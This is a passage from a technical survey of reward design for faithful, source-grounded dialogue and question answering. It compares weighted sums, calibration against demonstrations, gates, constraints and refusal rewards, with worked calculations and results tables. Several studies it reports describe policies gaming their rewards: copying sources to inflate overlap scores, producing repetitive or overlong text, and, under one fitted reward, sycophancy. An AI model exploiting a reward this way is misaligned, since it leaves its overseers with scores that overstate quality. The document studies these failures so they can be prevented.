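Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) ran into the problem of extremes more openly in *REMOR*. They trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers with a weighted sum of nine rewards. Eight of these are counts of sentences that do a particular job, such as criticizing, praising or suggesting a solution, divided by the length of the review. The ninth, METEOR, measures word overlap between the review and the manuscript. Like the faithfulness metric in Du and Ji's sum, it rises as the output gets closer to the source.

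The weights came from people who had compared pairs of reviews, by humans and by AI systems, and voted for one or declared a tie. Taechoyotin and Acuna started with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores. If reviews a and b have weighted sums sₐ and s_b, the model's probability that a wins is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sₐ − s_b))).

A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means finding the weights that make the actual votes as probable as possible. The method can handle inconsistent voters because a vote against the leader is unlikely but not impossible. It also uses the size of each difference, so a vote against a large lead changes the weights more than a vote against a tiny one.

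The standard fit gave negative weights to some rewards, including −0.20 for criticism and −0.74 for examples. The researchers found negative weights implausible for a good review and adapted the fit to handle ties and disallow negative weights.

They also tried convex optimization, a family of methods for problems in which any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Here every vote becomes a constraint. If a won, the weights c₁ to c₉ must satisfy

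Σ cᵢaᵢ ≥ Σ cᵢbᵢ + ε,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two reviews' scores on reward i and ε is a tiny positive number. This is the same kind of condition as "w must be above 0.714", but with nine unknowns. The program then looks for the smallest weights that satisfy every constraint. Two votes that conflict, like pairs 1 and 5 above, leave it with no solution. The published weights also break the published rules, since one is negative and they add up to more than 1. The program that produced them must therefore have been more lenient than the one in the paper.

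The adapted Bradley–Terry fit predicted votes best in a test on 130 samples, with an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for the better of the two convex versions. It gave METEOR 8.67 of a total weight of about 9. This large weight partly makes up for METEOR's small scores, but by hand calculation, METEOR still supplied about 82% of the reward that the resulting model earned.

Taechoyotin and Acuna used GRPO to train one model with these fitted weights and another with equal weights. The METEOR score was nearly twice as high with the fitted weights (0.063 versus 0.034), and the criticism score was lower (0.169 versus 0.310). After reading the reviews, the researchers found those from the fitted-weight model too long and redundant, and preferred the equal-weight model. This was their own impression rather than a blind evaluation, but they had no obvious reason to be harsh on weights they had fitted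 themselves.

The voters may have been sensible. Human reviews have a METEOR score of about 0.03, and near that level a review that shares more words with the paper probably discusses it more specifically. A weighted sum, however, rewards higher scores without limit, and the researchers point out that a METEOR score of 1 would require a review long enough to contain the whole manuscript. The votes were evidence that higher scores were better within the range of reviews people had seen, but not of how high the score should go.

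### What a demonstration reveals

A demonstration can show how closely an answer should follow the text, because the person who wrote it has already made that decision. In the accounting example, the human answer has a token F1 of 0.40 with the text, while the near-verbatim copy has 0.98.

If the human answer ought to win against the copy, this even sets a limit on the blending weight. The human answer matches the reference perfectly, since it *is* the reference, and the copy has a BLEU of 0.22. With token F1 as the faithfulness metric, ΔA is 0.78 and ΔF is −0.58, so the human answer wins only if w is below 0.78/1.36, or about 0.57. This calculation flatters the human answer by comparing it with itself. A second person's answer to the same question would match the reference less closely, and the limit would be lower. (Du and Ji's BERTScore varies less than token F1, which would make the limit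 higher.)

FaithDial's training set already has more than 18,000 reference replies, so limits of this kind would require no new data, while comparisons require an expert's time. Comparisons can still add information that the references lack, such as which of two imperfect replies is worse. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* argues generally that demonstrations and comparisons reflect people's preferences in different ways. A reward model estimated from both is therefore likely to be more accurate than one based on comparisons alone.

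### Aiming for the demonstration's score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to change what training aims for. In their method, reward calibration from demonstration, the policy no longer tries to get the highest possible score. For a prompt x, a reply y and a human demonstration y_d, the new reward is

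−(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²,

where R is the original reward. The best possible value is 0, which a reply gets by scoring exactly as high as the demonstration. A higher score costs as much as a lower one. The reply doesn't have to resemble the demonstration in any other way, so this is looser than imitation.

The accounting replies show how this would affect a faithfulness reward. The original reward in this table is token F1 against the text, and all values were calculated by hand.

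| Reply | Original reward | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.40 | 0 |
| "Ah, accounting is called the language of business." | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Near-verbatim copy | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| Human reference with "not" inserted | 0.39 | −0.0001 |

Under the original reward, the copy scores highest by a wide margin. After calibration it scores lowest, and the short paraphrase scores well. But the reply that contradicts the text now gets almost full marks, because its overlap with the text is almost the same as the human answer's. Calibration can keep a policy from over-optimizing a metric, but a metric that misses contradictions will still miss them.

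When there are several rewards, Rita and colleagues calibrate each one separately, rescale the results to a common average and spread, and add them. This is still a weighted sum, but the weights matter less than in an ordinary blend, where each reward pushes toward a maximum and the weights determine where the policy ends up. The demonstration reaches all the targets at once, so a policy could in principle do the same without trading one reward against another. When the targets are attainable together, the weights mainly affect how the policy reaches them.

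If someone applied this to Du and Ji's reward, with the reference answer as the demonstration, only the faithfulness part would change much. The reference gets the maximum BLEU score against itself, so the accuracy part would still reward matching it exactly.

### How calibration worked in practice

Rita and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, none of them dialogue. In the first, the language model Llama 2 continued passages from Wikipedia. The reward was the average log probability that a frozen copy of the model gave to each token. Maximizing this reward without calibration produced repetitive, unnatural text to which the frozen copy gave extremely high probability. With calibration, the policy's average reward came within 1% of the human level, and its text stayed readable.

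In the second task, the model had to finish positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a classifier scored how positive the result was. Maximizing this score without a KL penalty gave near-perfect rewards, but another language model rated the text's naturalness close to 0. The calibrated policy wrote about as naturally as a model fine-tuned on the human reviews and succeeded at the task more often. A KL penalty could also prevent the loss of naturalness, but only after a search for the right strength.

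The third task most resembles balancing accuracy and faithfulness because it has two conflicting rewards. The model summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the summaries. This reward favored long summaries, so Rita and colleagues added a second reward that subtracts a point for every token. For comparison, they trained policies on a weighted sum of the two and chose the length weight (0.005) that best matched the demonstrations.

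| Summaries | Preference reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 4.14 | 40.2 |
| Before training | 0.45 | 115 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.03 | 43.8 |
| Calibrated, preference reward only | 4.17 | 138 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weight | 4.68 | 50.2 |
| Calibrated, both rewards | 4.23 | 39.4 |

Calibrating both rewards came closest to the human figures and didn't require a search for a weight. But when only the preference reward was calibrated (the row above the weighted sum), the policy matched the human score almost exactly while writing summaries more than three times as long, because a target restrains only what the reward measures.

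The judge's ratings don't distinguish between the last two methods. Rita and colleagues added up the distances between each method's ratings and the demonstrations' ratings for success, factuality, naturalness and verbosity, and got 0.30 for both methods. Most of that total comes from the judge rating the models' summaries higher than the human ones, so it isn't clear that a smaller total would be better.

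The method also needs a demonstration for every training prompt and inherits the demonstrations' flaws. This would be a serious problem with Wizard of Wikipedia, where at most about a quarter of the human replies are faithful. If a wizard's anecdote about surfing scores 0.2 for faithfulness, a reply that scores 0.9 loses 0.49 points for being too faithful. FaithDial's rewritten replies would make much better targets. Rita and colleagues suggest that a model could predict the demonstration's score for prompts that have none, but leave this for later work.

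### Preference pairs without human judges

Naseem and colleagues at IBM trained a full reward model, which they call the grounded preference model, without paying anyone for new judgements. It scores a reply based on the document and the conversation. The model has hundreds of millions of parameters instead of one blending weight, and they trained it on about 2.5 million examples.

Training minimizes −log σ(r_win − r_lose), where r is the model's score for a reply and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula above. The loss is about 0.13 when the better reply scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

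Most of the examples are pairs from entailment datasets, and some match a correct reply with the wrong question. For others, the researchers had two language models answer the same question from the same document and counted the stronger model's reply as the winner. They also sampled replies at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and used those that several faithfulness checkers scored low as losers.

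The balance in this reward model depends on the mix of training examples. Entailment pairs mostly teach faithfulness. Pairs that rank a stronger model's response above a weaker model's teach whatever stronger models do better, which may include answering the question, writing fluently or writing more. Naseem and colleagues trained the language model Mistral-7B with PPO on several versions of the reward and had GPT-4 compare the results on 300 prompts. The version that used both kinds of pairs beat the version that used only entailment pairs by 62% to 23%. But adding the stronger-versus-weaker pairs lowered the reward model's overall score on TRUE, a collection of 11 faithfulness datasets, from 83.1 to 80.7, although its score on the dialogue part rose slightly. The researchers suggest that these pairs contribute more to general preference than to faithfulness.

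Two examples show how a reward can favour helpfulness or faithfulness too heavily. In the first, a user asks for the water temperature at the mouth of the River Welland, which the document doesn't give. After training with a reward model for general helpfulness, Mistral answers "15 degrees Celsius". After training with the grounded preference model, it responds that the document doesn't provide the temperature. In the second, a user asks how the sperm whale got its name. A policy trained on a pure faithfulness checker, WeCheck, gives facts about the whale's size, while the one trained with the grounded preference model answers that the name comes from spermaceti, a waxy substance.

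Naseem and colleagues report that their model beat both of these rewards by 7 to 9 percentage points. With 300 prompts, sampling error on such a margin is about ten points either way, so the totals are weak evidence of a difference, though the examples illustrate it. They also acknowledge that their model sometimes emphasizes the document so much that it neglects the question. A designer using a weighted sum could correct that by changing a weight, but correcting it here would mean changing the mixture of examples and retraining the reward model.

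### Weights that a person can correct

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, keep the weighted sum but make it much more detailed, and apply it to the general behavior of AI assistants. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how the models should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each response on each criterion and also ranks the responses overall. A linear fit then finds the weights that best predict the rankings. Because all the judgments come from AI, the study doesn't show how many human comparisons such a fit would need.

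The researchers treat the fitted weights as a first draft. When they inspected one set, they found that it rewarded sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion the user states. They changed the reward to penalize sycophancy, and the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training data. A large neural reward model might have learned the same bias, but nobody could have found it by reading a list of weights.

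Du and Ji could have made a similar correction when their FaithDial policy copied the text, by changing the weight and training again without asking the expert for anything more. It is less certain that this would have helped, because their reward has no separate term for copying. Similarly, Gaebler and colleagues want their criteria to cover a broad range of behavior because changing the weight on one behavior can shift others that the reward doesn't represent. In Du and Ji's scheme, an expert who dislikes copied replies can express this only by preferring the less faithful reply of a pair, which counts as a preference for accuracy in the fit.

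## What are the alternatives to a weighted sum?

In a weighted sum, a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on the other. Designers who don't want that trade can multiply the scores instead. They can also give credit for accuracy only to replies that pass a faithfulness check (a gate), or maximize accuracy while keeping average faithfulness above a set level (a constraint).

Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when *Wonderwall Music* came out and what kind of album it was. The knowledge text gives his birth date, the album's release date and his role in the Beatles, but doesn't mention films. The reference answer is that he was 25 and that the album was a film soundtrack, which the writer knew without the text. The accuracy and faithfulness scores in this table are made up.

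| Reply | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Sum, equal weights | Product | Gate | Constraint, λ = 0.5 | Constraint, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He was 25, and it was a film soundtrack." | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.27 | 0 | **0.70** | 0.30 |
| "He was 25." | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.575 | **0.30** | **0.40** | 0.425 | **0.475** |
| "He was the lead guitarist of the Beatles." | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

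The gate pays the accuracy score if faithfulness is at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. The constraint requires average faithfulness of at least 0.7 and scores each reply as

accuracy + λ × (faithfulness − 0.7),

where λ is a multiplier that training adjusts.

The sum narrowly favors the soundtrack reply, while the product and the gate favor the short one. Under the constraint, the short reply scores higher than the soundtrack reply once λ exceeds about 1.11. A weighted sum also favors the short reply once faithfulness has more than about 53% of the weight, which is the same ratio. A constraint is therefore a weighted sum at any given moment, but its weight can change during training.

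The guitarist reply is faithful but useless. The gate gives both this reply and the soundtrack reply zero, so training treats an irrelevant remark the same as an answer that is half unsupported. The constraint would rank the guitarist reply first if λ rose above 1.6.

Multiplying the two metrics gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units of either one, but it would work badly with the metrics in Du and Ji's reward. Raising BERTScore from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the product by less than 6%, while raising BLEU from 0.10 to 0.20 doubles it, so accuracy would dominate. A reply with a BLEU of zero would also get a reward of zero, however faithful it was.

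### Sums with more parts

Some designers keep the sum but add more terms. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, do this for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers single questions by searching Wikipedia, sometimes several times, and writing out its reasoning between searches. Their method, VERITAS, uses the reward

R = 1.0 × (right answer) + 0.05 × (reasoning supported by the passages) + 0.02 × (answer supported by the reasoning).

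An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts judges the reasoning. For the last term, a program checks whether the answer appears in the reasoning just before it.

With these weights, a perfectly faithful wrong answer earns a reward of 0.07 and an unfaithful right answer earns 1, so faithfulness mostly breaks ties between answers that are equally right or wrong. In the experiments, raising either small weight above 0.05 made performance worse.

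They also delayed the faithfulness terms. The first pass through the training data rewarded only right answers, and the other weights then rose gradually over half a pass. These are averages over seven datasets, in percent:

| Reward | Right answers | Reasoning supported by passages | Answer supported by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Plus supported reasoning | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
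| Plus supported answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Plus both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |
| Plus supported reasoning, without the delay | 43.3 | 76.6 | – |

The gain in accuracy is small but probably isn't noise, since three runs of the best version scored between 44.2 and 44.6. The gain in supported reasoning is less certain, because the same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the reward and measured the result. The term for supported answers seems unnecessary, since rewarding supported reasoning alone raised that score just as much.

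Zhou and colleagues delayed the faithfulness reward because applying it early appeared to limit exploration and let the policy exploit the reward. On average, the delay raised accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered faithfulness by 7 points. But on 2Wiki, a dataset of questions that need several facts, the undelayed version was both more accurate and more faithful. Its supported reasoning reached 59.5%, compared with 35.4% for the delayed version and 34.9% without any faithfulness reward. The undelayed version may be the better choice for a system that has to stick to its sources.

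### Eight hand-set weights for dialogue

Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, applies a longer sum to dialogue in English and Hindi. The data combine FaithDial, Wizard of Wikipedia and a set of customer-service dialogues, with Hindi versions from a translation model. The system receives a user's query and numbered passages, and has to cite the passages by number in its reply. GRPO then trains it on eight terms:

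| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Factual consistency, from an entailment classifier | 5 |
| Correct citation | 5 |
| Overlap in named entities | 3 |
| Attribution to the cited passage | 1.5 |
| Fluency | 1 |
| Length | −0.1 |
| Wrong citation | −5 |
| Hallucination | −10 |

The hallucination penalty applies only when a reply cites a passage number that doesn't exist, such as passage 3 when the system received only two. An invented claim that cites passage 1 doesn't trigger the penalty, although the entailment classifier may still lower its score.

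A large penalty also affects the other replies in the group. Suppose three acceptable replies score 8, 9 and 10. On their own, their GRPO advantages would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a fourth reply scores −2 because of a nonexistent citation, the first three advantages become 0.36, 0.57 and 0.78. Training now reinforces even the weakest of the three, and the differences between their advantages are much smaller.

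The GRPO stage added almost nothing. Pandya trained six models with 250 million to 7 billion parameters and compared their citation accuracy, hallucination rate, BERTScore and factual consistency before and after GRPO. None of these metrics changed by more than 0.008. Four of the models already had a measured hallucination rate of zero after supervised fine-tuning.

Pandya suggests several reasons: the scores had little room to improve, the KL penalty was too strong, the citation rewards were too coarse, or training was too short. Lack of room could explain most models' citation scores, but not their factual consistency scores. Factual consistency has a weight of 5, and its scores ranged from only 0.08 to 0.40 after supervised training, so they had room to improve. Short training is a more plausible explanation, since each model trained for only 500 steps with four replies per step.

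Another limit of reinforcement learning is that a bonus of 5 for a correct citation has no effect if none of the four sampled replies contains a citation. After supervised training, LLaMA-3.2-1B stopped citing passages in English altogether, and GRPO didn't restore the citations.

Even correct citations may be weak evidence that a model used the source. In a small test on Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, 77% of citations disappeared when the researcher removed the cited passage. After fine-tuning, none disappeared, and GRPO didn't change this. The model is rewarded for citing the right number, whether or not its reply depends on the passage.

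### Normalizing each reward separately

Adding more rewards to the sum makes the scale problem worse, because each has its own spread. *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* address this by normalizing each reward before summing, whereas standard GRPO normalizes the total.

The order matters even when both rewards have the same scale. Suppose accuracy and faithfulness are each worth 0 or 1, and training samples two replies to a prompt:

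| First reply | Second reply | Advantages, normalizing the total | Advantages, normalizing each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails both | passes faithfulness only | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| fails both | passes both | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

When GRPO normalizes the summed reward, a reply that passes both tests gets no more reinforcement than a reply that passes only one. Normalizing each reward separately preserves the difference.

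However, normalizing each reward separately also erases differences in scale that a designer chose deliberately. If one reply in a group of four cites a nonexistent passage, its normalized penalty is −1.73, whether the original penalty was 10 or 0.1. To make the penalty count for more, the designer has to apply the weights after normalization. High accuracy can also still compensate for poor faithfulness, as in any other sum.

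### A gate on accuracy

In a test case from *MedAgent-R1*, a model must recommend initial drugs for a man with diabetes who has had a heart attack. A model trained only to give correct answers correctly recommends metformin with empagliflozin. It adds that empagliflozin cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial, but the trial found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The model never retrieved the trial, and only one of the three claims in its evidence summary came from a source it had found.

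To discourage such answers, *MedAgent-R1* gives no credit for a right answer unless every claim in the evidence summary passes a check. The reward is

R = accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance of searches − 0.1 × (searches / 8).

Each claim has to cite a retrieved passage, and an entailment classifier scores how well the cited passages support it. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5.

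This creates a sharp drop in the reward. Without the search terms, the reward for a right answer whose claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.75 is 1 + 0.5 × 0.875, or about 1.44. If the last claim scores 0.65 instead, the reward falls to −0.25. A small classifier error can therefore decide whether training reinforces or discourages the answer. In a test on 200 annotated pairs, about one in eight of the claims the classifier flagged as unsupported were in fact supported.

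The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical exam and research questions. A separate model, GPT-5.5, judged the claims and rated the responses from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including factual support. The composite score is the average of those five ratings.

| Training | Accuracy | Uncited or unsupported claims | Composite score | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 3.42 | 3.25 |
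| Right answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 3.65 | 2.82 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 4.38 | 4.55 |
| Full reward without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 4.08 | – |
| No gate or faithfulness score | 74.8% | 28.5% | 3.85 | – |

Training on right answers alone nearly doubled the share of bad claims. The composite score still rose because correctness, relevance and consistency improved by more than factual support fell, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the composite. Training on the full reward improved accuracy slightly more and produced far fewer bad claims. Two physicians who checked 300 claims found a similar gap between the two versions.

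The gate accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding the faithfulness score without the gate cut bad claims from 28.5% to 12.8%, and adding the gate removed another 8 points. When the researchers kept the gate but lowered the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 0.1, the model covered the evidence that physicians considered important no better than it had after supervised training. So the gate still needs a graded score beside it. Raising the weight to 1 increased coverage further, but the model began to hedge and lost about a point of accuracy.

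### When a gate gives no signal

A gate works only if some sampled replies pass it. The chance of passing drops quickly with the number of claims:

| Chance that each claim passes | Chance that all four claims pass | Chance that none of eight replies passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 41% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 60% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 94% |

These figures assume that claims pass or fail independently. When all eight replies fail, each gets zero for accuracy and −0.5 for faithfulness, so their rewards differ only in the search terms. Training would then teach the model to search less often or more precisely, but not to be more faithful.

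*MedAgent-R1* avoids this by starting with supervised training on 38,000 examples filtered for correct answers and supported reasoning. About 83% of the resulting model's claims were supported, so roughly half of its four-claim replies should pass. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia's human replies would be a much worse starting point.

The gate also relies on the search finding the right passages. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell from about 75% to 58.5% for the fully trained model and to 69.4% for the model trained only on right answers. (The drops are approximate because the starting figures appear to be averages over the full benchmarks, not over the 800 questions in this test.) The larger drop confirms that the gated model relies more on its sources, which also means that a bad search harms it more.

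Most of these questions have a single right option, so accuracy is easy to score as 0 or 1. However, the researchers also tested the model on 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, a benchmark that includes multi-turn conversations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model trained with the full reward scored 64.5 out of 100 for safety, compared with 51.3 when trained on right answers alone, and its communication score rose from 55.1 to 62.8. This suggests the benefits aren't limited to exam questions.

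### A constraint with an adjustable weight

*MedAgent-R1* aims to maximize the chance of a right answer under the constraint that the evidence supports every claim. The researchers consider this problem intractable to solve directly because each verdict on a claim is yes or no, so they use the gate as a substitute.

A softer version constrains average faithfulness instead. If A is average accuracy, F is average faithfulness and c is the required level, the problem is to maximize A while keeping F ≥ c. Training maximizes

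A + λ × (F − c)

and adjusts λ after each batch of replies:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (c − F)),

where η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose c is 0.7 and η is 0.5. While average faithfulness is 0.5, λ rises by 0.1 per batch. If it starts at 0 and faithfulness doesn't improve, λ passes 1.11 after 12 batches, and the short reply to the Harrison question overtakes the soundtrack reply. Once faithfulness is above 0.7, λ falls again and accuracy counts for more.

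The multiplier's update rule increases the weight on faithfulness only when faithfulness is too low, so the multiplier can't simply shift toward the easier metric, as a weight chosen by the policy could.

A constraint might also have reduced the copying on FaithDial. With a BERTScore floor of 95, which the supervised model already met, λ would have stayed near zero while the score stayed above it, so extra copying would have added almost nothing to the reward. Rita and colleagues' calibration has a similar effect, but it requires a human demonstration for every prompt rather than a single threshold.

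Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested adjustable multipliers on dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Their two rewards measured word overlap with the reference reply and agreement with its intent. Raising these rewards beyond a certain level made the replies worse on a separate evaluation score. They therefore used constraints to keep each reward from rising past its useful level.

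A required level of faithfulness is easier to explain to a client than a weight of 0.92, but it has to be attainable. If the checker rejects so many good replies that no policy can average 0.7, λ keeps rising until accuracy hardly counts, and the guitarist reply gets the highest reward. λ can also overshoot because the policy takes time to respond to a new weight. And an average can hide serious failures. If 70% of replies are fully supported and 30% are invented, average faithfulness is 0.7 and the requirement is met, whereas a gate would reject every invented reply.

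### Making "I don't know" worth something

None of these rewards directly addresses when a system should admit that it doesn't know, and a plain accuracy reward favors guessing. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, make wrong answers cost more. (Nie and colleagues use the name FaithRL for a different method.) Their outcome reward depends on how the model performed before training:

- a right answer, or a correct refusal of an unanswerable question, earns y₀, the starting model's rate of wrong answers
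- a refusal of an answerable question earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −x₀, where x₀ is the starting model's rate of right responses.

In the paper, "hallucination" means a wrong answer, so a correct answer from memory earns the full outcome reward. The method also uses annotated evidence to adjust the credit for each reasoning step.

For an answerable question, if the model has a probability p of being right, answering beats refusing only when p × y₀ > (1 − p) × x₀, or

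p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀).

On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 59.2% of the time before training and wrong 16.3% of the time. At those rates, it should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 78%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 54.1% of the time and wrong 32.8%, the threshold is 62%. Each threshold is the starting model's share of right responses, excluding false refusals. Training therefore encourages the model to answer when its chance of being right is higher than that share.

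The researchers call the reward "geometric" because they derive it from the area of a triangle, which they use to compare a model before and after training. It isn't a geometric mean. If C and H are the trained model's rates of right and wrong responses, the area measure works out to

C − (x₀ / y₀) × H.

This is a weighted sum after all, with a weight taken from the starting model. It is also the paper's main evaluation metric, which gives a method trained to maximize it an advantage. The separate rates of right and wrong responses are more informative. These are averages over three datasets to which the researchers had added unanswerable questions or which already included them:

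| Training | Qwen: right / wrong / false refusal | Llama: right / wrong / false refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 / 16.2 / 16.0 | 62.3 / 30.4 / 7.3 |
| GRPO, right or wrong | 82.8 / 14.4 / 2.8 | 80.7 / 16.1 / 3.2 |
| Geometric reward only | 79.8 / 8.8 / 11.4 | – |
| Step credit only | 77.8 / 12.0 / 10.2 | – |
| Both parts | 82.4 / 7.3 / 10.3 | 84.3 / 9.8 / 5.9 |

For Qwen, the full method cut wrong answers by about 7 points compared with GRPO, but false refusals, calculated by hand as the remainder, rose by about as much. The method mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know" on questions that the text could answer. That can be worthwhile in a conversation about Medicare, but less so in one about surfing. Llama improved more convincingly, giving more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

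The formula is awkward for a strong starting model. If the model is right 90% of the time and wrong 2%, the weights make answering worthwhile only when it is about 98% sure, and a model that is never wrong would get no reward for being right. The weights also stay fixed as the model improves. For dialogue, a bigger difficulty is that the method must sort every reply into right, wrong or refusal, but in FaithDial the speaker often admits ignorance and then offers a related fact in the same reply.

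### Judging a long answer by what it lets a reader answer

Exact match works well for "Japan" and badly for a paragraph about where Super Mario comes from. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, get around this by scoring long answers indirectly. Their method, CANOE, has the model write its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and then a short answer of a few words. The reward adds three scores, each worth 0 or 1:

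- whether the short answer matches the reference
- whether the model can reach the correct short answer when the long answer replaces the original text
- whether the output follows the required format.

The long answer "Super Mario originated from Japan" passes because the model can read it and answer "Japan". A long answer that omits the country or gives the wrong one should fail. This tests relevance as well as support, because a faithful sentence about Mario's hat wouldn't help the model name the country.

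Si and colleagues added the second score because accuracy alone had failed in early experiments. Models trained only on short answers tended to copy pieces of the text and lost the ability to write long responses. They report that training with all three scores raised Llama-3-8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6%, putting it ahead of GPT-4o. The tasks include summaries and long answers to questions, but no dialogue.

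The training data may matter as much as the reward. The researchers used GPT-4o to write questions and passages around facts from Wikidata, a public database, producing 10,000 examples without human labelling. For some examples, they first replaced a true fact with a false one. If a passage states that Super Mario comes from France, the reference answer is "France", and a model that answers from memory gets it wrong. For these examples, an accuracy reward largely rewards faithfulness, because the reference answer contradicts what the model remembers. A designer could alter FaithDial's knowledge sentences and reference replies in the same way, though someone would have to check that the edited conversations still made sense.

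The indirect test is weaker for ordinary facts. A model that already knows where Mario comes from may answer "Japan" after reading almost any long answer, even one that doesn't mention the country. The test also misses unsupported extra claims. "Super Mario originated from Japan and is named after a warehouse landlord" passes even if the source text never mentions a landlord, because the extra claim doesn't prevent the correct short answer.

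A long answer that copies the whole text should also pass the test, since the model then reads exactly what it read before, so the test wouldn't have prevented the near-verbatim replies on FaithDial. The test also needs a question with a short, checkable answer. The Harrison and Medicare questions could be adapted, but there is no such answer when a user asks for more about accounting or mentions a fear of sharks.

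## What does a good conversational reply need besides accuracy and faithfulness?

A user who says that sharks scare them hasn't asked a question, so a good reply could sympathise, ask where they usually swim or suggest a lake instead. One reference answer can't represent all of these replies, and no encyclopedia sentence supports "Sorry to hear that". An accuracy reward and a faithfulness reward can therefore both give low scores to replies that people would like.

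### Many acceptable replies

*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives an example from a conversation about a break-in. The reference reply is "When was the break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?" would be just as good. By hand calculation, "Was anything stolen?" has a ROUGE-L of 0.29 with the reference because both contain "was", while "Is anyone hurt?" scores zero. An accuracy reward would teach the policy to prefer asking about stolen goods to asking about injuries, only because of that shared word. The paper adds that a single reference can also favor generic replies such as "I don't know", because they consist of common words.

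*RADE* (2023) attributes the variety of good replies partly to users who only want an enjoyable conversation. By that reasoning, the variety should be greater in FaithDial's chats about surfing than in answers to questions about Medicare. *RADE* keeps the reference but trains its scoring model to generate reference replies as well as judge candidates, to help it recognize other replies that would fit. Other metrics use no reference. They need examples of incoherent replies to learn from, which researchers have made by shuffling the turns of a conversation or inserting irrelevant ones, according to *CausalScore* (2024).

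### Sentences with nothing to check

A strict faithfulness score can be low even for FaithDial's human replies. In the surfing dialogue, only the last of the edited reply's four sentences paraphrases the definition of surfing. The other three are about the bot and the user's fear of sharks. A checker that measures the fraction of supported sentences would probably give this reply 0.25, while a bare copy of the definition would get 1.

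Questions are even harder, because they are neither true nor false, so no text can entail them. The editors still wanted them: later in the same dialogue, the original wizard claims to know a hidden cove with great waves, then asks, "Have you ever watched people surf?" The editors deleted the claim about the cove but kept the question.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues classified the faithful replies in each dataset by what each reply did. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 98.9% simply gave information. In FaithDial, the information often came with a follow-up question (35.5%), an opinion that the text could support (36.2%) or an acknowledgement of what the user had said (18.3%). The replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were mostly either dry and faithful or chatty and unfaithful, so a model trained on them had few examples that were both friendly and supported by the text.

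### Telling the model which style to use

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues found a way to train on all of Wizard of Wikipedia without imitating its inventions. They label each human reply in the training data with three control tokens, which are extra symbols at the start of the model's input:

- Objective voice: whether the reply avoids first-person singular pronouns, according to a word list.
- Word overlap: whether the share of the reply's words that occur in the knowledge text is in the top, middle or bottom third of the training data.
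- Entailment: whether a classifier trained on MNLI predicts that the text entails the reply.

The model is trained by ordinary imitation, but it also learns to associate each token with a style. When it generates a reply, the researchers always supply the tokens for objective voice, high overlap and entailment. They also tried resampling, in which the model writes up to ten replies, stopping when one passes all three tests.

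In an experiment with T5, the objective-voice token alone raised the share of entailed replies from 44.4% to 65.1%, even though that token depends only on pronouns. In this dataset, people who talk about themselves also tend to make unsupported claims. With all three tokens, the share reached 89.4%.

Three human raters then scored 100 replies from each version on a scale of 1 to 5:

| T5 version | Relevance | Faithfulness | Objectivity |
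|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4.84 | 3.66 | 2.82 |
| Control tokens | 4.66 | 4.64 | 4.53 |
| Resampling | 4.77 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Both | 4.82 | 4.42 | 4.30 |

Fluency was almost perfect throughout. The tokens raised faithfulness by nearly a point and lowered relevance by 0.18 points, which seems like a good tradeoff.

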